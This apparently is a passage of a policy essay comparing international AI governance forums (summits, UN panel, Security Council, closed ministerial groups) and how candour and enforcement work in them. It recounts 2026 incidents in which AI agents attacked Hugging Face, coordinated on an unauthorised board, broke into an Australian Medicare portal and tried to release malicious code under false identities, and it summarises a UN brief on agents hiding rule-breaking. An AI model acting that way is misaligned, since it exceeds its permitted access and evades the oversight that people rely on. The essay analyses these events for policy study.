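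The American refusal fitted a new policy. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain's stated reason was almost the opposite. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. Critics suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. Both explanations may be true, and the public evidence does not show how much each one mattered. The stated reason was at least consistent with Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the summit.

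New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. This time the United States, China and Britain all endorsed the declaration, as did most other participants, nearly 90 countries and international organisations in total. They called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI, and supported several voluntary projects, mostly on spreading access to the technology. Companies also made new voluntary commitments on data about how people use AI and on tests of how well models work in different languages. These subjects are useful but have little to do with weapons or loss of control.

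Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still backed the declaration, which suggests that backing it committed countries to little.

| Summit | Signatories of the main text | Notable absentees | Security risks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
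| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None of those attending | Catastrophic harm, cyber security, biotechnology, loss of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Weapons assistance and evasion of oversight; plan for common thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, United Kingdom | General language only |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | No leading AI power | General call for secure AI; voluntary projects |

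The summit texts included less about security as more countries signed them, but four summits are too few to separate the possible causes. Countries without frontier companies had good reason to ask for more attention to jobs, languages and access, and each new host chose an agenda that suited it. The American government also changed between Seoul and Paris, and the new one might have refused a detailed security text even in a group of ten.

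### The summit on military AI

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost the support of the largest powers in stages. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action at The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the second summit's "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither country endorsed the outcome of the third summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña in February 2026.

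Of the 85 countries that attended in A Coruña, 35 signed, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The signatories affirmed 20 non-binding principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and training for operators. They also agreed to share information about national oversight where security allowed.

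Delegates attributed some of the reluctance to strained relations between the United States and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, explained it more generally as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would like responsible limits but fears binding itself while its adversaries do not. This problem is familiar in arms control and probably worse for AI, because one state cannot see from outside how another's targeting software works. Still, most of the countries attending declined the A Coruña principles, although they were voluntary and mild.

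The UN has worked on the same subject more slowly. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin record in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that in 2025 the Secretary-General published his first report on AI in the military domain, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, also expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. Informal exchanges let states without advanced armed forces express their concerns but create no obligations.

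### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In 2023 António Guterres set up a temporary advisory group of 39 people from companies, governments and universities, with a term of one year, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*. The General Assembly then created two permanent arrangements, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

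The Panel's 40 experts review existing research and publish assessments meant to be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. They serve three-year terms and act independently of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. At the Dialogue, companies, academics and civil society groups join the governments.

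The resolution restricts both bodies to non-military matters. The Panel can therefore study whether a commercial model would help a terrorist make a virus, or whether a company can control its own agents, but not how an army picks targets. Some cases are hard to classify, such as an intelligence service using a commercial model to break into another country's power grid. The limit probably made the resolution easier to adopt, since states could support it without opening their defence ministries to review. It also prevents the Panel from studying military uses, the one field on the list of frontier risks where governments hold most of the secrets.

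Consensus ended when the Assembly voted on the Panel's members. In February 2026 it approved Guterres's 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The Panel can only publish research, so the objection must have been to what its research might lead to. The United States had no veto in the Assembly and could not block the appointments, and the Panel began work with American scientists among its members.

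The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven areas it covers, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, so frontier security is only one subject among many. Ressa told reporters that the Panel had been deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

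Even under that rule, the findings on frontier risks were blunt. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports that the members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. It also reports their conclusions that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems and that criminals have used AI to help with cyber attacks. The Panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

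The Panel also explained that governments find it hard to respond because they may act too late if they wait for strong evidence of a danger, but may regulate on a guess if they act early. Better access to evidence would ease this problem, but the Panel cannot provide it. Its members must work largely from published research and cannot order a company to hand over its logs. The Panel found that existing safety tools often rely on the limited test data that companies choose to disclose. Most countries, including some rich ones, also lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models themselves, as The Standard reported, so they cannot easily check what companies tell them.

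Governments discussed the report, which contained the Panel's warnings about control, cyber attacks and biological threats, at the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Assembly had not designed the meeting to negotiate a response. Under the resolution, the two countries chairing a Dialogue write a non-binding summary of the discussion. The chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. That would be the first negotiated text from the process, and it is unlikely to contain rules.

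Within days of the Geneva meeting, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Panel could respond because its mandate allows short thematic briefs between annual reports. It published the first brief as an advance unedited version on 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack. World leaders could therefore read it during their week in New York.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, restrict or stop an autonomous AI system. The definition is broader than permanent escape and includes cases that end well. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), researchers had long identified three conditions that could lead to loss of control. The system must have a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and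 an environment that permits it. Bengio said the attack had brought all three together outside a laboratory.

The experts offered two interpretations of the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cyber security, and the remedy is to isolate test systems better. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better isolation would help less in that case, because a more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

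The brief compares well with what the closed groups published. The Five Country communiqué of August did not mention the attack. Governments that were not in Sydney could read the Panel's analysis, but not whatever the ministers had said in private.

### The Security Council briefing of 23 September

The Security Council is not restricted to civilian matters, and it can in principle impose obligations. Until 2026 it had discussed AI in general terms. At its first meeting on AI, in 2023, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it for censorship and repression, according to The Straits Times. The Council held further formal meetings in 2024 and 2025. South Korea's president chaired the third, where speakers called for more international scrutiny and control mechanisms, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise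 and Perils of AI*.

At the end of 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the four took no position on AI governance, and attributes their caution to divisions among UN members over whether the Security Council should have any role in it.

France, which held the Council's monthly presidency in September 2026, called the fourth meeting. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, as saying that this meeting was the first to concentrate on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents an article in which the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot,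 gives his reasons for calling it. He cites the attack on Hugging Face and a second group of incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Both companies had already promised to make their models more secure.

Barrot adds that these were only the incidents France had been told about, and that it would be naive to think France knew of them all. France is a nuclear power with capable intelligence services and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. If it learns about runaway agents mainly from company announcements, most other governments are unlikely to be better informed.

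Trump had spoken to the General Assembly the day before. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, saying that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that the United States intended to stay well ahead of China. He accepted some need for caution and said his government would watch the technology closely "through the Department of Justice", The Straits Times reports. This suggests that he saw oversight as a job for national law enforcement. He also announced that American officials would call the technology "super intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. Guterres, in his own address the same day, asked for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", The Journal reported.

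The Council then heard from four outside speakers, who disagreed on much. Bengio said that companies admitted their products carried catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solution, and he called for a licensing system for frontier AI. He rejected their claim that competition leaves them no choice, saying the race is "the product of choices" they make themselves. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised that his company would slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can monitor them and keep them safe.

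Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried about concentration. Xinhua reports that he saw the greatest danger in the "asymmetry of powerful AI", both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He favoured open-source tools and warned against frightening people with images from science fiction. He said his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted, which complicates the case for improving cyber defence by keeping the best models among allies.

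On one point the four largely agreed, which was that governments need to hear about serious incidents. Each wanted something slightly different:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism.
- Altman wanted a fast and accurate way to report and classify incidents.
- Amodei proposed that governments notify one another of incidents significant for global security.
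- Delangue suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

Delangue's version would help a government in Australia's position most, because the company holds the trace and the victim lacks it. It would also expose companies the most, since a trace can reveal how their systems work and which attack methods succeeded.

Amodei also proposed that governments start with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, while building ways to evaluate models and verify commitments. Washington and Beijing would give up little under such a ban, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop these weapons. But without verification the ban would add little to the existing treaty, and verification is the harder part of his proposal.

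The governments disagreed more than the briefers did. Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN, and said that AI capabilities must not advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, according to 尚 and 谭. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that Britain would make AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Fu Cong, China's ambassador, wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight on development and security. His position was closer to the French one than to the American one, though he made no specific commitment.

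Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that such bodies should share good practice to help countries build their own capacity, The Indian Express reported. The Panel had found that most governments lack the expertise to assess frontier models, which gives his argument some support. But his argument also supports the kind of work the Panel does, which the United States had voted against seven months earlier.

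The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. There is no sign that the Council adopted any text afterwards. A formal statement by its president requires the consent of all fifteen members, and any permanent member can veto a resolution, so the American position left France little chance of securing either. Some governments turned instead to a separate Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that week. Barrot now describes the briefing as the first stage of an international effort at regulation that will take time but is "irreversible". He chaired the meeting, so he has reason to present it favourably, and a later Council president could choose another subject.

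### Shared assessments without access or enforcement

Broad forums have been best at establishing shared facts. The report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has continued through three changes of host, and the UN's Panel gives every member state an expert assessment of an incident that most could not have investigated themselves. One government cannot easily stop the Panel, as the United States found in February. The Panel will keep publishing regardless of which government holds the Council's presidency or hosts the next summit.

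These forums have also produced public statements endorsed by rival states, which the G7 cannot do. Some of these statements are much stronger evidence of agreement than others. By supporting the Bletchley Declaration, China acknowledged catastrophic risks in writing, and since then neither Beijing nor Washington can easily dismiss the idea as a foreign invention. The New Delhi statement has many more endorsers, but their support mainly shows that almost nobody objected to the word "secure".

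The summits and the United Nations have not secured access to any model or to confidential test results, and no state has accepted a limit on what its companies may build. The summits have not written the common thresholds discussed in Seoul. None of these forums has set up the incident reporting that all four briefers requested in September, so if an AI agent entered a government's systems, that government would still depend on the developer to explain what happened.

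## Do governments speak more openly in closed meetings?

The main argument for closed ministerial groups is that ministers admit more when outsiders cannot hear them. A minister who would never tell the UN Security Council that her country's hospitals run on unpatched software might tell four trusted colleagues and get their help. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on central bankers, trade negotiators and European ministers, and their findings partly support it. But the argument only holds if the ministers have something to admit, and in the best-documented AI incidents of 2026 a company had the facts first.

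### How an audience changes a negotiation

The political scientist David Stasavage modeled the reasoning with game theory in *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004). A public sends a negotiator to bargain for it. It cannot be sure that she shares its interests, and it knows less than she does about what the other side would accept. If the talks are open, the public judges her loyalty by the positions it sees her take.

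A negotiator who gives way early looks disloyal to her public, because that is what a disloyal negotiator would do. Even a loyal negotiator therefore has a reason to hold out when she can see that a compromise would serve her public better. The negotiator across the table is under the same pressure. If both hold out, the talks can fail even though an available deal would have left both publics better off.

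When negotiators meet in private, the public sees only the result. A negotiator gains nothing at home from a tough speech, so she can compromise when that is sensible. But the public also finds it harder to tell whether she was disloyal or lazy, because a stubborn opponent could have caused the same poor result. Privacy is therefore least harmful to a public that already has good reason to trust its negotiator.

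Stasavage found support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes over opening national parliaments to the public, and in a more recent one over the EU's Council of Ministers. These cases show that the pressures are real, but not how large the effect is.

The model fits some of what closed groups do on AI. At Evian, allies wanted access to American models, and the United States wanted assurance about who would use them. An ally could probably promise tighter controls on its own companies more easily in private than in front of them. The model applies less directly to the meeting in Sydney, where ministers mostly exchanged information. But a minister who fears looking weak to voters has a similar reason not to admit a failure in public.

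Private bargaining can also hurt people outside the deal. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could talk publicly or privately. When participants had to compete, they used the private channels to seek favours from whoever held power. When the experimenters required all communication to be public, competition fell and participants shared the gains more equally. Allies who each lobby Washington separately for "trusted partner" status are in a similar position to the participants who competed through private channels.

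According to *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of the World Trade Organization (WTO), states seem more likely to settle disputes when they negotiate in private, but privacy also lets them strike deals that disadvantage other countries. So a closed meeting may produce more agreement without a better result for everyone it affects.

### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts show

Testing whether privacy makes people more candid requires a record of what they said in private, and closed meetings rarely leave one. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, is an accidental exception. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes. Members believed that staff later erased the tapes, and did not know that typed transcripts stayed in the archive.

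Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The archive held 17 years of transcripts, which surprised even many senior officials, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected secrecy with what they said when they expected publication.

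Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress that members of its monetary policy committee needed to test half-formed ideas on each other. He feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" if they expected it to be published.

The transcripts confirm that members disagreed more in discussion than in public. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, recorded whether each member wanted the same interest rate as Greenspan, a higher one or a lower one. Members dissented in 7.5 per cent of official votes but disagreed in around 30 per cent of the internal discussions of short-term rates. Meade also cites a study of the late nineteenth-century US Supreme Court, which found dissent rates of 9 per cent in official decisions and 40 per cent in private conference. A unanimous ministerial communiqué is therefore weak evidence that the ministers agreed.

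Public dissent also depends on an institution's habits. Meade reports that dissent in official votes at the Bank of England averaged 17 per cent over several years from mid-1998, more than twice the American rate.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) asked what changed after 1993. In their model, committee members care about their careers and about what outsiders will think of their judgement. If the discussion may become public, a member who is unsure of his view has a reason to side with the chair, because he would rather be wrong with others than alone. As the model predicts, the transcripts show members voicing less disagreement with Greenspan once they expected publication.

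A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 could mislead, though, because members might have argued less for reasons unrelated to the transcripts. The economy changed over the same period, and President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used the same event but tried to remove such influences. Their main analysis covers the four years on either side of the change and the 19 members serving when it happened. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a statistical method that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about. They also looked separately at two parts of each meeting. Members first present views of the economy that they have spent weeks preparing, then respond to the chairman's interest rate proposal, with less chance to prepare.

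After 1993, members used on average 53 per cent more numbers when discussing the economy, or almost four more per member at each meeting. They also used about 9.5 per cent more words, though the statistical evidence for that increase is weaker. The meetings became more scripted, with members speaking at greater length about interest rates but making fewer separate statements and asking fewer questions.

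To find out whether concern for reputation caused this, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. A recession or a new fashion in economics should affect both groups, but newcomers have more to prove and so should react more strongly to publication. They did, in two ways:

- In the prepared discussion, newcomers cited more figures and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests that they had done more work beforehand.
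- In the discussion of interest rates, they spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

Publication therefore seems to have made newer members both better prepared and more conformist. To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how far each member's topics spread to colleagues, using a method similar to Google's for ranking web pages. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially over what Greenspan talked about. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation mattered at least as much as the loss from conformity. But influence is an indirect measure of a discussion's quality, and the researchers did not show that the committee set better interest rates as a result.

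### How far ministers resemble central bankers

The FOMC resembles a closed ministerial group in some ways. It is small, the same people meet repeatedly, and under Greenspan the committee strongly preferred consensus. Ministers, like central bankers, have careers to protect.

But FOMC members serve one country and work towards shared goals, while ministers represent governments whose interests may conflict. Central bankers mainly want outsiders to think them competent. Ministers also need voters to think them loyal, which is the pressure in Stasavage's model. And the FOMC has to set an interest rate at the end of its meeting, whereas ministers can end theirs with only a communiqué.

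The Federal Reserve also never opened its meetings to the public. Its minutes record what members discussed but not who said what, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Come with me to the FOMC* explains, and the full transcript is published after five years. The studies therefore compare meetings that members expected to stay secret with meetings whose transcripts they expected to be published after five years. A live audience would probably affect ministers more, but this evidence cannot show how much more. Publication after five years might also affect ministers less than central bankers, since many ministers will have left office by then.

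The tendency to conform probably applies to ministers, and the benefit of expecting scrutiny may too. If so, the G7 and the Five Country Ministerial gain some frankness by keeping their discussions secret but lose a reason to prepare well, because voters won't find out if a minister had nothing to contribute on loss of control.

Research on the EU's Council of Ministers comes closer to diplomacy. *Negotiating with your mouth full* uses data on the Council's negotiations from 1990 to 2019, including the use of informal breaks. It argues that opening formal meetings to the public gives negotiators a reason to move sensitive subjects to less visible settings, such as those breaks. Central bankers also talked privately. Hansen and colleagues cite a former governor's recollection that Greenspan used to visit each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

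Broad forums also leave room for private talks, which narrows the difference between the two kinds of forum. Delegates at the UN can speak publicly and then talk frankly in private, and the Security Council holds closed consultations. A public meeting does not prevent candour among governments that already trust each other. But the most useful exchanges may include only the governments invited to the private talks, so a broad forum's membership can overstate how many governments hear them.

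### Why intelligence agencies prefer small groups

Governments have intelligence sources to protect as well as politicians' reputations. If an Australian agency intercepted messages in which a hostile group described using a particular AI model to break into water plants, Canada would want to know. But if the group found out that somebody was reading its messages, it would change how it communicates and Australia would lose the source.

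The Australian agency exercises originator control by marking its report with the names of the governments that may see it. It can also write a version that leaves out how it obtained the information. More governments can then read the warning, but they will find it harder to judge whether it is true.

Security clearances narrow the audience further. Officials normally have to pass background checks to see classified information, and must need it for their work. Ministers usually get access because of their office, but some of their advisers do not. Most engineers at AI companies presumably lack clearance, so the person who could best explain an AI agent's behaviour may be unable to see the intelligence about who was using it.

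Each additional government adds officials, computers and offices from which a secret can leak. Suppose, for illustration, that every government has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a given secret and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one leak among *n* governments is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for the Five Eyes, 33 per cent for a group of 20 and 98 per cent for all 193 UN members. A small group can also work out more easily who leaked, which discourages leaking.

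The number of governments in a group is only a rough guide to the risk of leaks. How many people see a secret, and how well their governments protect it, matter at least as much. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 and Jack Teixeira's in 2023 both came from inside the United States, the largest member of the Five Eyes. A sixth government with a few carefully vetted readers might add less risk than another thousand readers in Washington.

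The Five Eyes channels that Britain and Canada plan to use for sensitive AI reports are valuable because they have vetting, secure computers and agreed rules. A larger organisation could in principle have those too.

### Keeping secrets in a large organisation

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson make that case in their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). They start with a government that knows another state is breaking an international rule. Publishing the evidence may expose a spy or reveal what the government's satellites can see, so it may stay silent, and the violation continues.

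An international organisation can help if it can receive the evidence in confidence, then analyse and act on it without releasing it. Carnegie and Carson tested this idea on nuclear proliferation, war crimes, trade and foreign investment, using statistics, interviews and archives. They found that organisations with effective systems for protecting secrets obtain more sensitive information, and that this increases cooperation.

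The prosecutor of the tribunal that tried war crimes from the former Yugoslavia could accept information in confidence and use it to find other evidence, but could not disclose it without the provider's consent. The court's rules in effect gave providers originator control. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can use intelligence from governments, even though the agency has more than 170 member states, including bitter rivals.

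Such organisations can have many members because the supplier of a secret only has to trust a small number of staff and the rules they work under. The drawback is that other members may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Governments with large intelligence services also gain influence, since they choose which secrets to hand over.

No international organisation has a comparable system for frontier AI. To handle a company's confidential records, the UN's scientific panel would need vetted staff, secure storage and rules on who may see what. Carnegie and Carson's research on trade and investment is encouraging because some of the secrets in those fields are commercial, and an AI company that hands over an agent's trace has similar worries about competitors.

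But a government that reports a rival's nuclear programme wants the organisation to act, whereas an AI company that reports its own runaway agent exposes itself to investigation. Guaranteed confidentiality would make reporting less damaging to the company but would not give it a reason to report. So the book shows that candour does not require a small membership, but not that a larger body would have persuaded OpenAI to tell Australia sooner.

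### The breach that the ministers in Sydney did not know about

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It turned to the portal after failing to obtain non-public data from another Australian agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

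The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

The order of events determines what any minister could have shared:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had the information |
|---|---|---|
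| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | Nobody appears to have noticed |
| 11–12 August | OpenAI finds and records the breach | OpenAI |
| 25–26 August | The Five Country ministers meet in Sydney | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | OpenAI; the email sits unread |
| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff open the email | Services Australia |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | Services Australia and the intelligence agency |
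| 17–19 September | The minister responsible for the agency learns of the breach, followed by the offices of the prime minister and other ministers | The government |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York | The public |

Most accounts agree on these dates, with small differences. Information Age puts the breach between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in universal time and in the United States. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. The documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The 84 days that Australian officials cite run from 18 June to 10 September.

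The ministers therefore met in Sydney about ten weeks after the breach and two weeks after OpenAI had recorded it. OpenAI did not tell anyone in the Australian government until 15 days after the meeting. According to Information Age, Tony Burke, who hosted the meeting, learned on 19 September that an AI agent had broken into his government's portal. He could not have told his four colleagues about it at the August meeting, however much he trusted them.

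Burke's American colleague might have known more, since OpenAI is an American company, but there is no public evidence that it had told the US government. The ministers could still have discussed the July attack on Hugging Face, which was already public, and whatever their agencies knew about hostile groups. If OpenAI had alerted Australia in mid-August, Burke could also have described the flaw, and the other four countries could have checked their own similar portals.

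A private meeting with the company apparently did not help either. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time. If he did not, even a completely frank conversation would not have revealed it.

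OpenAI's explanation for the delay differs from those in theories of negotiation. The company said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had wanted to give the agencies a full account, and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is plausible, since OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs, but the company also had time to consider its legal position and reputation. The public evidence does not show how much those concerns contributed to the delay.

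The government was slow as well. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for reporting security flaws, which staff checked once a day. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator. These bodies all belong to one government, so foreign originator control cannot explain the delay. Services Australia had rated the breach's impact "low" and focused on confirming and fixing the flaw. When a ministerial aide asked whether the AI Safety Institute was involved, Services Australia's security chief said it was not.

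Some confidentiality made sense at this stage, because others could have used the flaw if the government had announced it before taking the portal offline. Privacy also gave officials time to repair the system and prepare for awkward questions, and their messages show that they were thinking about publicity. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, the security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The aide who wanted to bring in the institute observed that "we will get asked when they were advised".

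### What the Hugging Face disclosure achieved

Information about the July attack on Hugging Face reached governments much faster, because the company noticed the attack and disclosed it publicly. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so a government with no intelligence partners could read about it on the same day as the United States. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

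Outside researchers could then examine it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published its investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Five Country ministers finished their meeting the same day, so they probably had little or no chance to discuss the findings.

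Hugging Face's public disclosure also helped Australia learn of the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it discovered the breach while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. If Hugging Face had dealt with the attack quietly, OpenAI might have begun its review later or not at all. There is no sign that a meeting between governments played any role.

Two incidents are too few to establish that public disclosure always works better. Hugging Face detected its intruder and Australia's systems did not, which probably explains much of the gap in timing. Companies can also be selective in what they publish. OpenAI released reports on six other incidents on 16 September, but the Medicare breach did not appear to be among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI had a slower procedure for cases affecting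 third parties, which could explain the omission.

Information about unrepaired flaws also has to stay private for a while. In August, Australia lacked a confidential warning from the company to an office that would read it immediately. Such a warning requires a trusted recipient and a company that is willing or obliged to send it. Neither requirement depends on whether ministers meet in a group of five or 193.

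### Why claims of candour are hard to check

The Medicare documents are unusually detailed because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them and the government tabled them in parliament. For the Sydney meeting, the public has only the communiqué and what ministers chose to tell reporters. Burke's statement that AI dominated the talks does not indicate whether anyone admitted a failure.

Evidence about how openly ministers speak in closed meetings comes mainly from the participants, who have reasons to describe the meetings as valuable. They may also be sincerely mistaken. For example, a minister may be impressed when a colleague admits one weakness, without knowing that the colleague left out three others. The absence of leaks does not show whether ministers spoke openly, because it could mean either that they protected important secrets they had heard or that they heard none.

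The research on the Federal Reserve was possible only because staff had kept transcripts and the Fed later published them. If the Five Country ministers had a transcript and released it after the same five-year delay, outsiders could read in August 2031 the discussion that led to the communiqué's three paragraphs on AI.

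## Can either kind of forum enforce what it agrees?

Ministers can speak frankly, reach an agreement and then ignore it. Whether ignoring it has consequences for them depends on four properties of the agreement. It is binding if a government that violates it is breaking the law, and precise if outsiders can tell what would count as a violation. It is verified if someone else checks what the parties do, and it has penalties if a party loses something by violating it.

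A text can have any of these properties without the others. If five governments promised, with no legal force, to test every new model above a certain size and send each other the results within ten days, their promise would be precise but not binding. A treaty that required "suitable steps" against dangerous AI would be binding, but other parties would struggle to prove that anyone had broken it.

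Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call an arrangement hard when it has precise, legally binding obligations and gives a third party, such as a court, authority over them. Soft arrangements are weaker in at least one of these respects. Governments often prefer soft arrangements, so a soft arrangement is not necessarily a failed attempt at a hard one.

A communiqué is usually soft in every respect. The Sydney promise of "timely access" to frontier models, for instance, was neither binding nor precise, nobody was assigned to check it, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

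Informality also has advantages for governments. Lipson (1991) explains in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that a treaty stakes a country's reputation on a promise, which makes the promise more credible. An informal agreement stakes less, but governments can reach it quickly and quietly, without ratification, and can change or abandon it more easily. In 1962, President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis with a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey, which he could hardly have put to the Senate as a treaty. Flexibility is useful for frontier AI too, because a treaty that listed dangerous capabilities in 2023 would probably have needed rewriting by 2026.

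Closed groups have one informal means of enforcement. The Five Countries rely on each other for intelligence every day, so a minister who breaks a promise must face the same few colleagues again, and they may be less helpful. When a government ignores a declaration with 90 endorsers, no particular endorser is likely to press it. But this pressure works best between equals, and the other four countries need American intelligence and models more than the United States needs anything of theirs.

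### What a good compliance record can hide

Governments mostly keep their international promises. In the 1990s, several scholars concluded from this that punishment mattered little. They thought states broke agreements mainly because the text was ambiguous, they lacked the means to comply, or circumstances had changed. They proposed technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more openness about what each party was doing.

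Downs, Rocke and Barsoom object in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that states choose which promises to make. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and hears few mistakes in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. States may likewise comply because they avoid promises they would be tempted to break.

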